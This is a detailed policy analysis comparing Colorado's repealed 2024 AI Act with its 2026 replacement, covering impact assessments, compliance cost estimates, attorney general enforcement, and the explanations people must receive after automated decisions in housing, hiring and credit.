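Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools for bias and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer could decide that its software played too small a part in decisions for the law to apply, and outsiders couldn't check. Colorado's "substantial factor" test was broader than New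 York's, but Colorado companies would also have made the first judgment about whether it applied to them.

Enforcement in New York was weak too. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's review of 32 companies had found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

Colorado's government started some of the work before the 2024 Act took effect. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the state's Office of Information Technology began to catalog agencies' AI systems and evaluate their risks. The catalog was needed because many agencies had acquired AI features through updates to ordinary office software, and an agency can't test a tool it doesn't know it has. These steps don't show that any agency's decisions became fairer.

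*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) examines how US financial institutions check their algorithms against fair lending law. It describes their programs as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice, and argues that the way regulators design the rules shapes the testing companies do. It also describes itself as the first empirical study of how these institutions test for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. If the oldest programs had no empirical study until 2026, the lack of good evidence on newer ones is not surprising.

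There is better evidence that a review would have found disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, 2026) studied real decisions by one vendor's hiring algorithms at several employers. It found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of 1,746 positions, using the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance. Some of those disparities may have been lawful, and the study did not test whether impact assessments reduce them.

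The study is also useful for how it counted. It looked at each position separately, where an earlier study had reported only totals across all applications. Totals can hide a lot. Suppose a tool produces these results for two jobs:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Job B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 1.13 |
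| Both jobs together | 160 of 400 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 1.00 |

The 2024 Act required a review of each system but didn't specify whether to count job by job. An employer could have reviewed this tool honestly, looked only at the last row and missed the problem in Job A.

No study seems to compare how applicants fared before and after a law made companies write impact assessments, so the case for the duties rests mostly on reasoning. Some tools produce large gaps, and a company that looks for gaps will find more of them than a company that doesn't. Whether it then fixes them probably depends on how easy the fix is and whether anyone else will see the results.

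### What the duties would have cost

Businesses objected that the work would be expensive. *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden*, by the employment law firm Littler, called the burden "onerous" for any employer doing business in the state. The most detailed estimate is in *The Economic Impact of Colorado's AI Policy* (2025), by the Common Sense Institute, a free-market think tank. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, extended the institute's method to the whole country. There are also two official figures. One is the amount Colorado's legislature gave the courts to comply with the Act. The other is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* (August 2025) and covers that state's rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits together.

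| Source | Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute, six industries | About 40,000 jobs and over $4 billion of GDP lost in 2030 | An assumed 1% rise in production costs |
| Common Sense Institute, technology sector | 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP lost in 2030 | An assumed cut of about 40% in the sector's contribution to growth |
| Common Sense Institute, personnel departments | $49.7 million to $99.4 million in direct costs | An assumed rise of 5% to 10% in spending on HR technology |
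| Crenshaw, whole country | 92,000 jobs potentially lost | The Institute's method |
| Colorado courts, one system | $71,834 in the first year, then $65,164 a year | Half a staff position |
| California, typical business | $6,058 to $65,312 at first, then $20,431 a year | An official estimate for all three sets of rules |

The Common Sense Institute estimated the loss of 40,000 jobs by assuming that production costs would rise by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services, and putting that number into an economic model. It didn't measure what an impact assessment costs. It said that 1% was conservative, that data were scarce, and that it wanted to show how even a minimal burden could do significant damage, although the study was supposed to find out whether that was true.

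One percent is a lot for a large company. A hospital group that spends $1 billion a year would have had to spend $10 million on compliance. The figure is more believable for companies just too big for the exemption. At the courts' price, half a staff position would be about 1% of costs for a company that spends $6.5 million a year. But the model applied 1% to entire industries, including companies that use no AI in their decisions and companies small enough to be exempt.

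The bigger problem is in the technology estimate, which starts from research by Jia, Jin and Wagman on the European Union's general privacy law. They found that the amount raised in an average venture capital deal fell by 39.6% after the law took effect. Applied to venture capital in Colorado, that drop would eliminate 764 jobs in 2030. The Institute then cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about the same percentage, which raised the estimated loss to 30,359 jobs. Research on venture deals doesn't support that roughly 40-fold increase.

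The estimate for HR departments is the most plausible of the three. The Institute cites average HR spending of $2,810 per employee, of which 8.4% goes to technology, so a 5% to 10% rise in technology spending is roughly $12 to $24 per employee. The range is still a guess, as the Institute called the true cost "unknown" before offering it.

People who repeated the Institute's numbers made them sound more certain. The Institute had taken a 1% drop in productivity, assumed in a Florida study, and calculated what the same drop would do to Colorado. Crenshaw says the Institute "projects" that the law will cause the drop. A piece on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *In the News* (2026) page still cited the $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs at the end of June 2026, more than a month after the governor signed the repeal.

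The official figures are lower, but neither is directly comparable. California's $20,431 a year is about 0.07% of revenue for a business that takes in $28 million, the revenue level the agency used to count larger firms. That figure includes cybersecurity work that Colorado never required, but California's rules may also differ from Colorado's in ways that lower costs. Such estimates depend heavily on how regulators write the rules. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reported that the projected cost over ten years fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion after the agency changed its draft. California also projected $282 billion in benefits, but most of that comes from reduced crime, so the figure is of little use for judging effects on discrimination.

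The Colorado courts' budget contains the only money in the table that legislators actually set aside for the 2024 Act. The courts believed the Act covered software that gives people on probation a risk score, and they asked for seven full-time positions. Legislators funded half a position, one-fourteenth of the request. At the same price per position, the full request would have cost more than $900,000 a year.

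State agencies also disagreed about which of their systems the Act covered. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the original fiscal note included no money for agencies, on the assumption that the Act applied to no existing state system. This disagreement supports the business complaint better than the job forecasts do, because if state agencies couldn't agree on what the law covered, a company with 60 employees and no lawyer on staff could not have been sure either.

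### How the Act limited the work

The Act had several provisions that reduced the cost, and a flat 1% doesn't reflect them:

- **Similar systems.** One assessment could cover a comparable set of systems. An employer with 12 tools of four kinds might have written four assessments a year and carried out 12 reviews.
- **Other laws.** An assessment that a company made under another law counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) listed this as "interoperability". A company that had assessed the same tool for California could have reused much of the work.
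- **Outside help.** A contractor could write the assessment or carry out the review.
- **Developers' documents.** Developers had to supply, where feasible, the information a deployer needed for an assessment, for instance in a model card, which is a short standard description of what a model does and how its makers tested it.

Together, these provisions could have made assessments cheap for customers of the same software, because a screening company could have written most of one assessment and given it to hundreds of landlords. But the company would have been judging its own product, and it wouldn't have known that a particular landlord refused everyone who scored below 60 or had many applicants with vouchers. A shared assessment would therefore have been less likely to find problems specific to one landlord.

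The provisions also left some uncertainty because the Act didn't define "comparable" or "reasonably similar". Without rules from the attorney general, a cautious company might have done the work twice. Based on the California and court figures, a typical covered company would probably have spent tens of thousands of dollars a year, which is a serious expense for a firm with 60 employees but a very small one for a hospital group.

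### What survives

The 2026 Act keeps a few pieces of the old system. Developers must tell deployers about known limitations and risks and give them instructions for monitoring. Deployers must keep compliance records for three years, which may include "documentation of material mitigation changes". But the Act doesn't require deployers to test or mitigate anything, so a landlord who never compares pass rates will have no such changes to record.

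The insurance statute that both AI laws defer to, § 10-3-1104.9, still requires insurers to maintain a risk management framework for the algorithms and outside consumer data they use, and to assess whether that use unfairly discriminates. The insurance commissioner's rules have applied these requirements to life insurers since 2023 and to auto and health insurers since 2025.

Some other companies must write assessments under the Colorado Privacy Act, a 2021 law on personal data. It requires a "data protection assessment" for uses of data that carry a heightened risk of harm. These include profiling that creates a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact or certain other injuries. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things like a person's finances, health, reliability or behavior.

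The assessment required by the attorney general's 2023 privacy rules is more demanding in one respect than the repealed one in the 2024 Act, because it requires fairness results more directly. A company that uses profiling for important decisions must explain how it evaluates the system for fairness and disparate impact, include the results, and update the assessment at least once a year.

The trouble is how few of the relevant decisions the Privacy Act reaches. It generally applies to companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Colorado residents a year, or 25,000 if they also profit from selling such data. It also has long lists of exemptions:

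| Decision | Privacy Act assessment? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or promotion | No | The act excludes people acting as employees or job applicants |
| Bank loan | No | It exempts financial institutions under federal financial privacy law |
| Insurance policy | Usually no | The same exemption, though the insurance statute applies |
| Tenant-screening score | Usually no | Most landlords are too small, and federal credit-reporting law covers most screening reports |
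| Medical care | Mostly no | It exempts health information that HIPAA protects |
| Public benefits | Mostly no | It exempts most data that state and local governments hold |
| Place on a large private online course | Possibly | No exemption clearly applies |

The Denver landlord, with 1,500 applicants a year, is far below the threshold. The company that sells the score probably handles enough data to meet it, but its screening reports are largely exempt because federal law regulates them. So from 2027, neither will normally have to find out whether the score is unfair to people with vouchers.

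The 2026 Act includes job applicants in its own definition of "consumer". It sets aside the Privacy Act's exclusion of employees and applicants, but only to let them correct wrong data about themselves. An applicant can make an employer fix a wrong employment date, but the employer doesn't have to assess how its software treats people with gaps between jobs.

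## What the attorney general and the public can find out

The 2024 Act required companies to publish summaries about their systems on their websites, report discrimination they discovered, and give the attorney general their assessments and other documents on request. The 2026 Act removed these duties. It still requires developers to give their customers documents, though fewer than before, and it adds record keeping and a yearly count of enforcement cases.

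### Public statements

The 2024 Act required a developer to summarize, on its website or in a public inventory, the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. The developer had to update the summary within 90 days of a substantial modification. A deployer had to list on its website the types of systems it used, explain how it managed the risks of each, and describe "in detail" the nature, source and extent of the information it collected and used. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

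Much of this could have been boilerplate. The Denver landlord might have written that it used automated tenant screening and that a manager reviewed the results every year. It wouldn't have had to name the product or publish any figures. The part about information required more detail, because the landlord would have had to disclose that it used eviction records and where it got them.

Even vague statements would have shown which companies used the software. A reporter, for example, could have found out which large landlords scored their applicants without applying to each one. From 2027, the closest substitute is the notice a deployer must give before a decision, which it can post publicly. That notice shows that the company uses covered software, but not what kind or what the company does about bias. Developers don't have to publish anything.

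Nobody can judge from experience how useful the statements would have been, because companies had little reason to publish them while the court barred enforcement.

### Reports of discrimination

A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. A developer had the same deadline, counted from when its own testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, or from when a deployer sent it a credible report. A consumer's complaint to the developer, which xAI had asked about, did not start the period, because the report had to come from a deployer. The developer also had to warn every known customer.

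Under this arrangement, a landlord who found discrimination had to tell the attorney general but not the screening company. Unless the landlord or the attorney general passed the finding on, the company's other customers would not have learned of it.

A bigger problem was that a deployer that filed a notice of algorithmic discrimination was telling the attorney general that it had probably broken the law, because the Act defined such discrimination as an *unlawful* result. Documents that the attorney general demanded were exempt from open-records requests, but the Act didn't expressly exempt these notices, so a newspaper might have obtained them unless another exception applied. A company that followed a recognized risk framework and had already cured the violation could report it fairly safely, because it had a defense. Other companies had a strong incentive to decide that a gap between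 groups was justified and therefore not reportable.

The reporting duty remains in force through December 31, 2026. If a company discovers discrimination on or after October 3, its 90-day reporting deadline falls after the Act ends, so it may argue that it never has to report. That argument is weaker if the company waited on purpose, because the Act also requires reporting without unreasonable delay.

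The 2026 Act doesn't require anyone to report discrimination to the attorney general, but it keeps part of the requirement that developers warn their customers. Developers must describe known risks and give notice of changes to a tool's limitations "within a reasonable time". A screening company that finds its score unfair to people with housing vouchers will probably have to tell the landlords who use it. The Act doesn't require the landlords to tell anyone else or to stop using the score.

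### Documents on request

The 2024 Act let the attorney general demand a deployer's risk management policy, impact assessments and related records, and the documents a developer had to give its customers. Companies had 90 days to comply. The attorney general didn't need to suspect a violation first, so he could have written to the 20 largest landlords in Denver, compared their assessments, and looked more closely at any landlord whose figures were bad or missing.

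From 2027, the attorney general has only the general investigative powers of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's main law against deceptive business practices. He had these powers under the 2024 Act too. They let him demand written statements under oath, question witnesses, inspect records and issue subpoenas. He can subpoena emails and raw data, which the 2024 Act's document requests mostly did not cover.

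To use most of these powers, though, the attorney general needs cause to believe that a company has engaged in a deceptive trade practice. Breaking the 2026 Act counts as one, but using a biased tool doesn't by itself break the Act. If a landlord sends every notice on time, the attorney general has little ground under the Act to demand its scores, even if he suspects they disfavor some group. He would have to rely on another law, for instance by filing a charge with the Colorado Civil Rights Commission.

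The attorney general may also find no analysis to demand, because most deployers will no longer have to write one. The Colorado Privacy Act still lets him request data protection assessments without suspecting a violation, but few of the companies that make these decisions have to produce them.

### What developers owe their customers

Developers must still give deployers documents about each system, but most of the material on bias is gone.

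| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Reasonably foreseeable uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones |
| Training data | Types of data, how the developer checked their suitability, and possible biases | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
| Limitations and risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable, including discrimination | Known |
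| Testing | How the developer evaluated performance and reduced discrimination before release | Not required |
| Mitigation | Steps taken against discrimination risks | Not required |
| Instructions | Use, misuse and monitoring | Use, monitoring and human review |
| Help with the deployer's own duties | Information for assessments and notices | Information for notices |
| Updates | No general duty to tell customers | Notice of material updates and other important changes |
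| Recipients | Deployers and other developers | Deployers |

The most important change is that SB 26-189 requires companies to disclose only "known" risks, while the 2024 Act also covered "reasonably foreseeable" ones. Suppose two companies sell tenant-screening scores. One tests its score on 50,000 past applications, finds that voucher holders do badly, and must disclose this to every landlord who buys the product. The other never tests, so it has nothing to disclose, and a landlord comparing the two sets of documents could easily conclude that its product is safer. The 2024 Act would have required the second company to describe how it evaluated the score for discrimination, and an empty answer would have been noticeable.

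The 2026 Act also requires developers to tell customers about changes to a tool's "risk mitigation", but it doesn't require them to describe the original mitigation. A landlord could therefore receive notice of a change to a safeguard that the developer had never described.

The attorney general's rules could restore some of what the documents lost. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, which accompanied the August draft, Rule 5 would clarify what developers must disclose about "testing," among other things. The draft rule doesn't mention testing, and the department asked in its notice whether it should.

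Requiring developers to disclose that they haven't tested a product for bias would help buyers most, because developers would no longer benefit from not testing. The legal basis for such a rule is arguable. A developer that has never tested its product knows that it hasn't, and this could count as a "known limitation". Developers could reply that legislators deleted the duty to describe bias evaluations and that the attorney general can't restore it.

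Buyers and sellers of software have different interests in disclosure. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out that stricter disclosure rules could help employers, who rely on developers' information when they choose tools. Another part of the August draft would give buyers some leverage. As Fisher Phillips reads it, an employer couldn't use a tool in Colorado employment decisions if the vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for an individual result.

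The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law would add several more details:

- **Monitoring.** A developer "should" explain how to monitor the tool, including, where appropriate, by collecting and analyzing aggregate data. A landlord who followed such instructions might end up comparing pass rates, but the draft doesn't say that a landlord must follow them.
- **Sensitive data.** The description of training data must be detailed enough to show whether it included sensitive or biometric data.
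- **Trade secrets.** A developer that withholds information must cite its legal authority. If the reason is a trade secret, it must still meet the requirement in a way that doesn't reveal the secret.
- **Components.** A company that builds covered software into its own product must make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documents and pass them on.

The last of these would partly replace the 2024 Act's requirement that developers inform one another. It may do little for products built on general-purpose language models, because most makers of those models don't have to provide any documents that a company could pass on.

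### Records and yearly reports

Deployers must keep compliance records for three years after each decision, and developers must keep theirs for three years after creating them. These records will mostly be version numbers, change logs and copies of notices.

Such records wouldn't necessarily reveal bias. To prove that it sent its disclosures, a landlord needs a list of the people it refused and what it told them. It doesn't need a list of the people it accepted, because a public posting satisfies the duty to notify applicants beforehand. An investigator needs both lists to calculate a pass rate. Many landlords will have both anyway, but the Act doesn't clearly require them to keep both.

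From January 2028, the attorney general must report on enforcement at the Department of Law's annual hearing before legislators. The report must give separate figures for developers and deployers on:

- cases filed
- cases completed
- cure periods offered, meaning time to fix a violation
- cure periods that companies failed to meet
- violations where no cure was possible.

It doesn't have to name companies or describe what they did wrong.

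There will probably be only two of these reports, in January 2028 and January 2029, because the 2026 Act puts the reporting duty in the same subsection as the cure period, and that subsection expires on January 1, 2030. The duty ends just before legislators could see whether enforcement changes once companies lose the cure period. The first report may be nearly empty, because the order in xAI's lawsuit will prevent enforcement for at least the first weeks of 2027.

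Legislators required annual reports from chatbot operators under a separate law, but a company that scores thousands of job applicants has no similar duty. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the reports must include the operator's protocols on suicide and self-harm and the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services, and the department must publish the data.

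### Enforcement, cure and penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce either law. District attorneys, who normally also enforce the Consumer Protection Act, have no role. Both laws treat a violation as a breach of that act, so they carry the same maximum civil penalty of $20,000 per violation, with each affected consumer counted separately. The laws differ mainly in what the attorney general can sue over and what a company can do to avoid a penalty.

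| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Possible violations | Lack of reasonable care, missing assessments, unreported discrimination, missing notices | Missing notices, documents or records; refusing correction or a required review |
| Second chance | A defense for companies that found and cured the violation themselves and followed a risk framework | 60 days to cure after the attorney general's notice, until 2030 |
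| Who must prove what | The company must prove the defense | The attorney general must show a knowing or repeated violation to skip the cure period |

If the Denver landlord refused 540 applicants in 2027 because of their scores and sent none of them the required disclosure, the maximum penalty would be $10.8 million, though a court would be very unlikely to award anything close to that. If the attorney general considered a cure possible, he would first have to send a notice of violation, and the landlord would pay nothing if it cured the violation within 60 days.

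The 2026 Act doesn't define "cure". It could mean sending 540 late letters, or only starting to send letters to future applicants. A strict attorney general could argue that nobody can cure a missed 30-day deadline. A letter that arrives months late is of limited use to applicants because someone else already has the apartment.

The attorney general doesn't have to give a company time to cure a violation if he can show that it violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. The Act doesn't specify whether 540 missing letters are a repeated violation or one mistake with 540 results. Crenshaw asked for a rule limiting "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That might not help this landlord, because a company that never sends the letters has a systemic failure. If the attorney general discovers another violation after he has sued, the court can treat a cure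 within 60 days of written notice as a reason to reduce the penalty.

The 2026 Act's cure period is more generous than the old defense in one way, because it lets a company wait for the attorney general to find its violations. The old defense was only for companies that found their own. But the old defense had no end date, whereas from 2030 the attorney general can sue without offering anyone time to cure.

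In the cover letter to the October draft, the office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. An intentional violation is normally also a knowing one, so the office largely won't have to offer a cure period in the cases it plans to pursue first. Companies that make honest mistakes would be a low enforcement priority and would also get a chance to cure them, at least for a while. Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, Colorado doesn't allow a third in a row, and his successor can choose different priorities.

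The budget also points to light enforcement. Legislators provided $46,190, which pays for 0.4 of a full-time position, or two days' work a week. The money covers the budget year that ends in June 2027, so it has to pay for both writing the rules and the first six months of applying them. Colorado's courts received more than that to bring a single system into line with the 2024 Act. The department's other consumer-protection lawyers can also work on cases, so enforcement isn't limited to what the appropriation funds, but they have the rest of the state's consumer law to enforce too.

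### How the office would learn of a biased system

The Aurora employer's software rejected more women than men because it penalized employment gaps. Under the 2024 Act, the employer's yearly review should have found the difference. If the penalty did not predict job performance, the employer would then have had to report the discrimination. If the employer never did the review, the attorney general could have asked for its assessment, though he would have had to pick this employer out of thousands. The Act would probably have exposed only a minority of such cases, more of them through document requests than through employers' own reports.

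Under the 2026 Act, the Colorado Attorney General's office will depend mainly on complaints, which anyone can file through its website. Each rejected woman should receive a disclosure about her own application, but the statute doesn't require the disclosure to show group results or mention the attorney general. If three of the women complain, the office will know that three people think they deserved an interview, but it may not know how women fared as a group.

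Complaints about the same product may become easier to connect. SB 26-189 requires an employer to give a rejected applicant the product's name, version and developer on request, which the 2024 Act didn't. If applicants to 30 employers complained about the same product, the attorney general's office could spot a pattern that no single employer would see. This depends on applicants asking for the name and including it in their complaints.

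If nobody complains, the information has to come from an employee, a reporter or a private lawsuit. Neither Act adds protection for employees who speak up. The attorney general's office could also test some tools by sending employers pairs of invented résumés that differ only in a gap in employment. That would be harder with tenant-screening scores, because invented applicants have no credit history.

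## What a person must be told about the reasons for a decision

The 2026 Act no longer expressly requires companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, though the attorney general's draft rules would restore that requirement. The 2024 Act never required companies to explain a system's inner workings. The common summary that Colorado dropped the requirement to explain how AI systems make decisions is therefore only partly right. The same is true of Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, which lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the things the new law omits.

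### What each statute requires

Under the 2024 Act, a deployer that decided against someone had to state "the principal reason or reasons" for the decision. As enacted by the Colorado General Assembly, the statement also had to cover:

- the degree to which the AI system contributed to the decision, and the manner in which it did so
- the type of data the system processed
- the source or sources of that data.

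None of this required the deployer to disclose a formula, a list of weights or the training data. The deployer also had to describe the system in plain language before the decision, but a few sentences would probably have been enough.

The words "degree" and "manner" required more than they seem to. A Denver landlord who refused everyone who scored below 60 would have had to disclose that the score decided the matter through a fixed cut-off. Saying that the score was considered "among other information" would have been misleading.

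The 2026 Act requires disclosure in two steps. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, explain the rights to correction and human review, and say how to request more information. If the person asks, the deployer must also provide the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the system used. The deployer must provide these additional details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.

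Someone who never asks will therefore learn less about the data than they would have under the 2024 Act, which required every statement to give the data's type and source.

The 2026 Act is more naturally read as requiring the landlord to describe what it decided and how it used the software, without giving reasons. The landlord could write, "We refused your application for apartment 12. We used a screening score, and a manager made the final decision." Legislators left the old law's phrase "principal reason or reasons" out of the new one, and a court would probably give that some weight. The text still leaves some room to argue that reasons are required. A lawyer for the rejected tenant could say that nobody can describe the role of a score without saying what lowered it.

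The Colorado General Assembly kept a similar phrase elsewhere in the 2026 Act. A person who carries out a human review must be able to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". A landlord that offers a review therefore needs to know why the score was low, but the statute doesn't expressly require the landlord to tell the applicant.

### Four explanations of one refusal

"Explaining a decision" can mean at least four things. Suppose the woman in Denver earns $4,300 a month and applied for an apartment that rents for $1,800. A court record shows an eviction filing against her in 2023. The software scored her 54 out of 100, and the landlord refuses anyone below 60. These figures are invented, and the table shows what each kind of explanation could tell her.

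| Explanation | What the landlord could write | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | August draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's general logic | "The software predicts whether applicants will pay on time. It uses credit history, eviction filings, and income compared with rent." | Only a short description, before the decision | Not required, though data categories are available on request | Not required |
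| Its role in the decision | "The software gave you a score. We refuse everyone below 60, and no employee studied your application." | Required | Required | Required, including the role of any human reviewer |
| The reasons for this outcome | "Your score was low because of an eviction filing in 2023 and an income of 2.4 times the rent." | Required | Not expressly required | Required, with some exceptions |
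| What would have changed it | "You would have scored 70 without the filing, or 65 with an income of $5,400 a month." | Not required | Not required | Only in some cases |

Each explanation has a different use. The general logic would be more useful to a reporter or a researcher than to her, because it is the same for every applicant. From the role, she learns that no employee has considered her circumstances, which gives her a good reason to ask that one do so. The reasons let her find a mistake. If the eviction filing concerned another woman with the same name, she would recognize the error from the reasons, but not from the first two explanations.

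Computer scientists call the fourth kind a counterfactual explanation. It would show her that she could have passed with the filing on her record if she had earned more or applied for a cheaper apartment. A list of reasons doesn't show whether she has to fix one problem or both. Counterfactuals have limits too. Many changes could lift a score over 60, so the company has to choose which ones to mention, and some, like erasing a true court record, are impossible. The developer may also change the software before she applies again.

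The common summary is wrong about the first two rows, because neither law required much in the first and both require the second. It is right about the third row, at least as far as the statute goes, and the information in that row is the most likely to help someone catch an error.

### What the draft rules put back

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to write rules on these disclosures, and the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law would require companies to give specific principal reasons for a decision. Citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough, but saying that the refusal followed the company's "internal standards or policies" would not.

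In several respects the August draft goes further than the 2024 Act's text did:

- **Scores.** If a principal reason rested on a score, the company must disclose the person's score and the personal data behind it. In the draft's example, a tenant who must pay a double deposit learns that the landlord's software put the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score.
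- **Inferences.** If the software inferred something about the person, the company must identify the inference and the data that led to it. An employer that rejected someone because of a guess about socioeconomic status, drawn from past jobs and address, would have to admit it.
- **Automatic refusals.** If one fact was enough for a refusal under the company's rules, the company must name that fact.
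- **Missing information.** If the problem was an incomplete file, the company must list what else it would have needed.

The last two come close to the fourth kind of explanation. A family told that it earned more than a program's fixed limit knows exactly what would have changed the result. The Denver applicant would learn her score, but the draft doesn't clearly require the landlord to tell her that 60 was the cut-off, or how many points she lost for the eviction filing. A company may volunteer statistics on how other people scored.

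The draft also requires accuracy. A company that can't explain why its software influenced a decision breaks the law, even if it bought a system that nobody can interpret. The statute makes an allowance for information that a developer never supplied, but that wouldn't help the company because it applies only to the details that people must request.

Some of the draft's examples are weak. One model letter tells a student that she will receive only half of a school's tuition, and lists her income, bank statements and high school grades as the principal reasons. Those are just the three inputs the software used. She can't tell whether her family earned too much or her grades were too low, which would call for very different responses. The draft also accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, although a patient with several conditions would not know which one affected the decision.

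Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on October 24, addresses this weakness. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to the decision, so that people can identify its grounds, investigate what may be wrong and raise an objection that matters. The letter to the student about her scholarship would then state that her grade average was 2.9 and that full scholarships usually went to students above 3.5. A school can easily add those numbers if its software already has them.

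The October draft moved the disclosure provisions from Rule 6 to Rule 7. The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about hiring. As Staney quotes it, the adopted Rule 6.2 keeps a presumption of material influence for scores that the company reviewed. Companies have to follow the adopted Rule 7 on what they disclose, and its wording may differ from both drafts.

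### Naming the sources

Under the August draft, a company must name each source when a person asks where the data came from. The landlord would have to name the court, the data broker that collected the filing, and any company that passed it on, rather than just say "public records." If the person asks through the company's web page or toll-free number, the answer must be available immediately. The company has ten business days to answer requests sent by mail or email.

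The October draft kept this requirement, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that it exceeds the statute. The 2026 Act requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, and Crenshaw reasoned that categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. Crenshaw also objected to the draft's presumption that a company knows where its vendors and their suppliers got their information. For companies that make many decisions, tracing each source might be impossible without exposing trade secrets or helping fraudsters.

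The argument based on the word "categories" is unconvincing because the statute applies that word to the data, not the sources. "Eviction records" is a category of data, and the Denver County Court is a source of those records. Knowing one doesn't make the other redundant. If legislators had wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources, they could have written that.

Crenshaw's objection to the presumption is stronger. The statute limits these details to what the deployer can provide with the information it receives from the developer. A landlord can't name a screening company's suppliers if the company never disclosed them, and a rule that presumes the landlord knows them is hard to reconcile with that limit.

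The Chamber would prefer that companies disclose categories of sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies" or "public records". This would not help the Denver applicant much, because she can't ask "public records" to correct a mistake. The Chamber's fallback proposal, that each company name only the source that gave it the data directly, is more reasonable. She would then at least know whom to ask next. If that source is a credit bureau or a tenant-screening agency, federal law already entitles her to see her file and, in most cases, to learn where the agency got the information.

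### Can a rule restore what the legislature removed?

The same question applies to the principal reasons themselves. Fisher Phillips told employers that the August rules "go well beyond the statute", including on what a company must tell a rejected applicant. An agency's power to fill in the details of a law doesn't let it add a duty that the legislature decided against.

The best argument against the rule is that the old law required principal reasons, and the 2026 Act, which replaced it entirely, dropped that phrase from the list of what a person must receive. The Act's examples of what the rules may cover also omit reasons for the outcome. They include the data a company must disclose, how to describe the system's role, guidance for particular sectors, and how Colorado's disclosures fit with other laws.

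The attorney general can reasonably answer that the list isn't complete, because it is introduced by "may include". More importantly, the legislature wrote that the purpose of the rules is to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". A letter telling a woman only that she was refused and that a computer helped is understandable but not very meaningful. The legislature also expressly left the specific elements of the disclosures to rulemaking, which suggests that it hadn't settled every element itself.

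A court could uphold the requirement for reasons or strike it down. The requirement seems easier to defend than the presumption about upstream sources, because it fits the stated purpose and contradicts no limit in the text. But a duty that exists only in a rule is less secure than one in a statute. A future attorney general could repeal it without a vote of the legislature, and a company could challenge it in court.

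EPIC and the groups that joined its comments called the proposed rules a positive step but worried that companies could still evade responsibility. That worry is understandable when it comes to reasons, because the company writing the letter decides which reasons were the principal ones and the applicant has no way to check.

### Federal credit notices

Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender must either state the specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score or cite "internal standards or policies", a phrase that Colorado's August draft also uses.

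Federal law doesn't require much detail, though. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A denial letter may cite "length of residence" without adding that two years was too short.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to anyone who refuses a person because of a consumer report, including most landlords who buy screening reports. The landlord must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the landlord relied on a credit score, the applicant must also receive the score and the key factors that lowered it. But the law doesn't otherwise require the landlord to give reasons for the refusal.

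| Law or rule | Reasons for the refusal | The person's score | Where the data came from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, at once or on request | No | No | Usually 30 days from a complete application |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Only the factors behind a credit score | If it is a credit score | The reporting agency's name | No fixed number of days |
| 2024 Act | Yes | Not expressly | Yes | No fixed number of days |
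| 2026 Act | Not expressly | No | On request | 30 days from the decision |
| August draft rules | Yes | If a principal reason rested on it | On request, by name | 30 days from the decision |

Under the 2026 Act, a creditor does not need to send a separate state notice if its federal notice "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements. The federal notice must still include whatever Colorado requires. To do this, the creditor can add a brief statement that covered software materially influenced the decision, and directions for getting more information or using the rights to correction and review.

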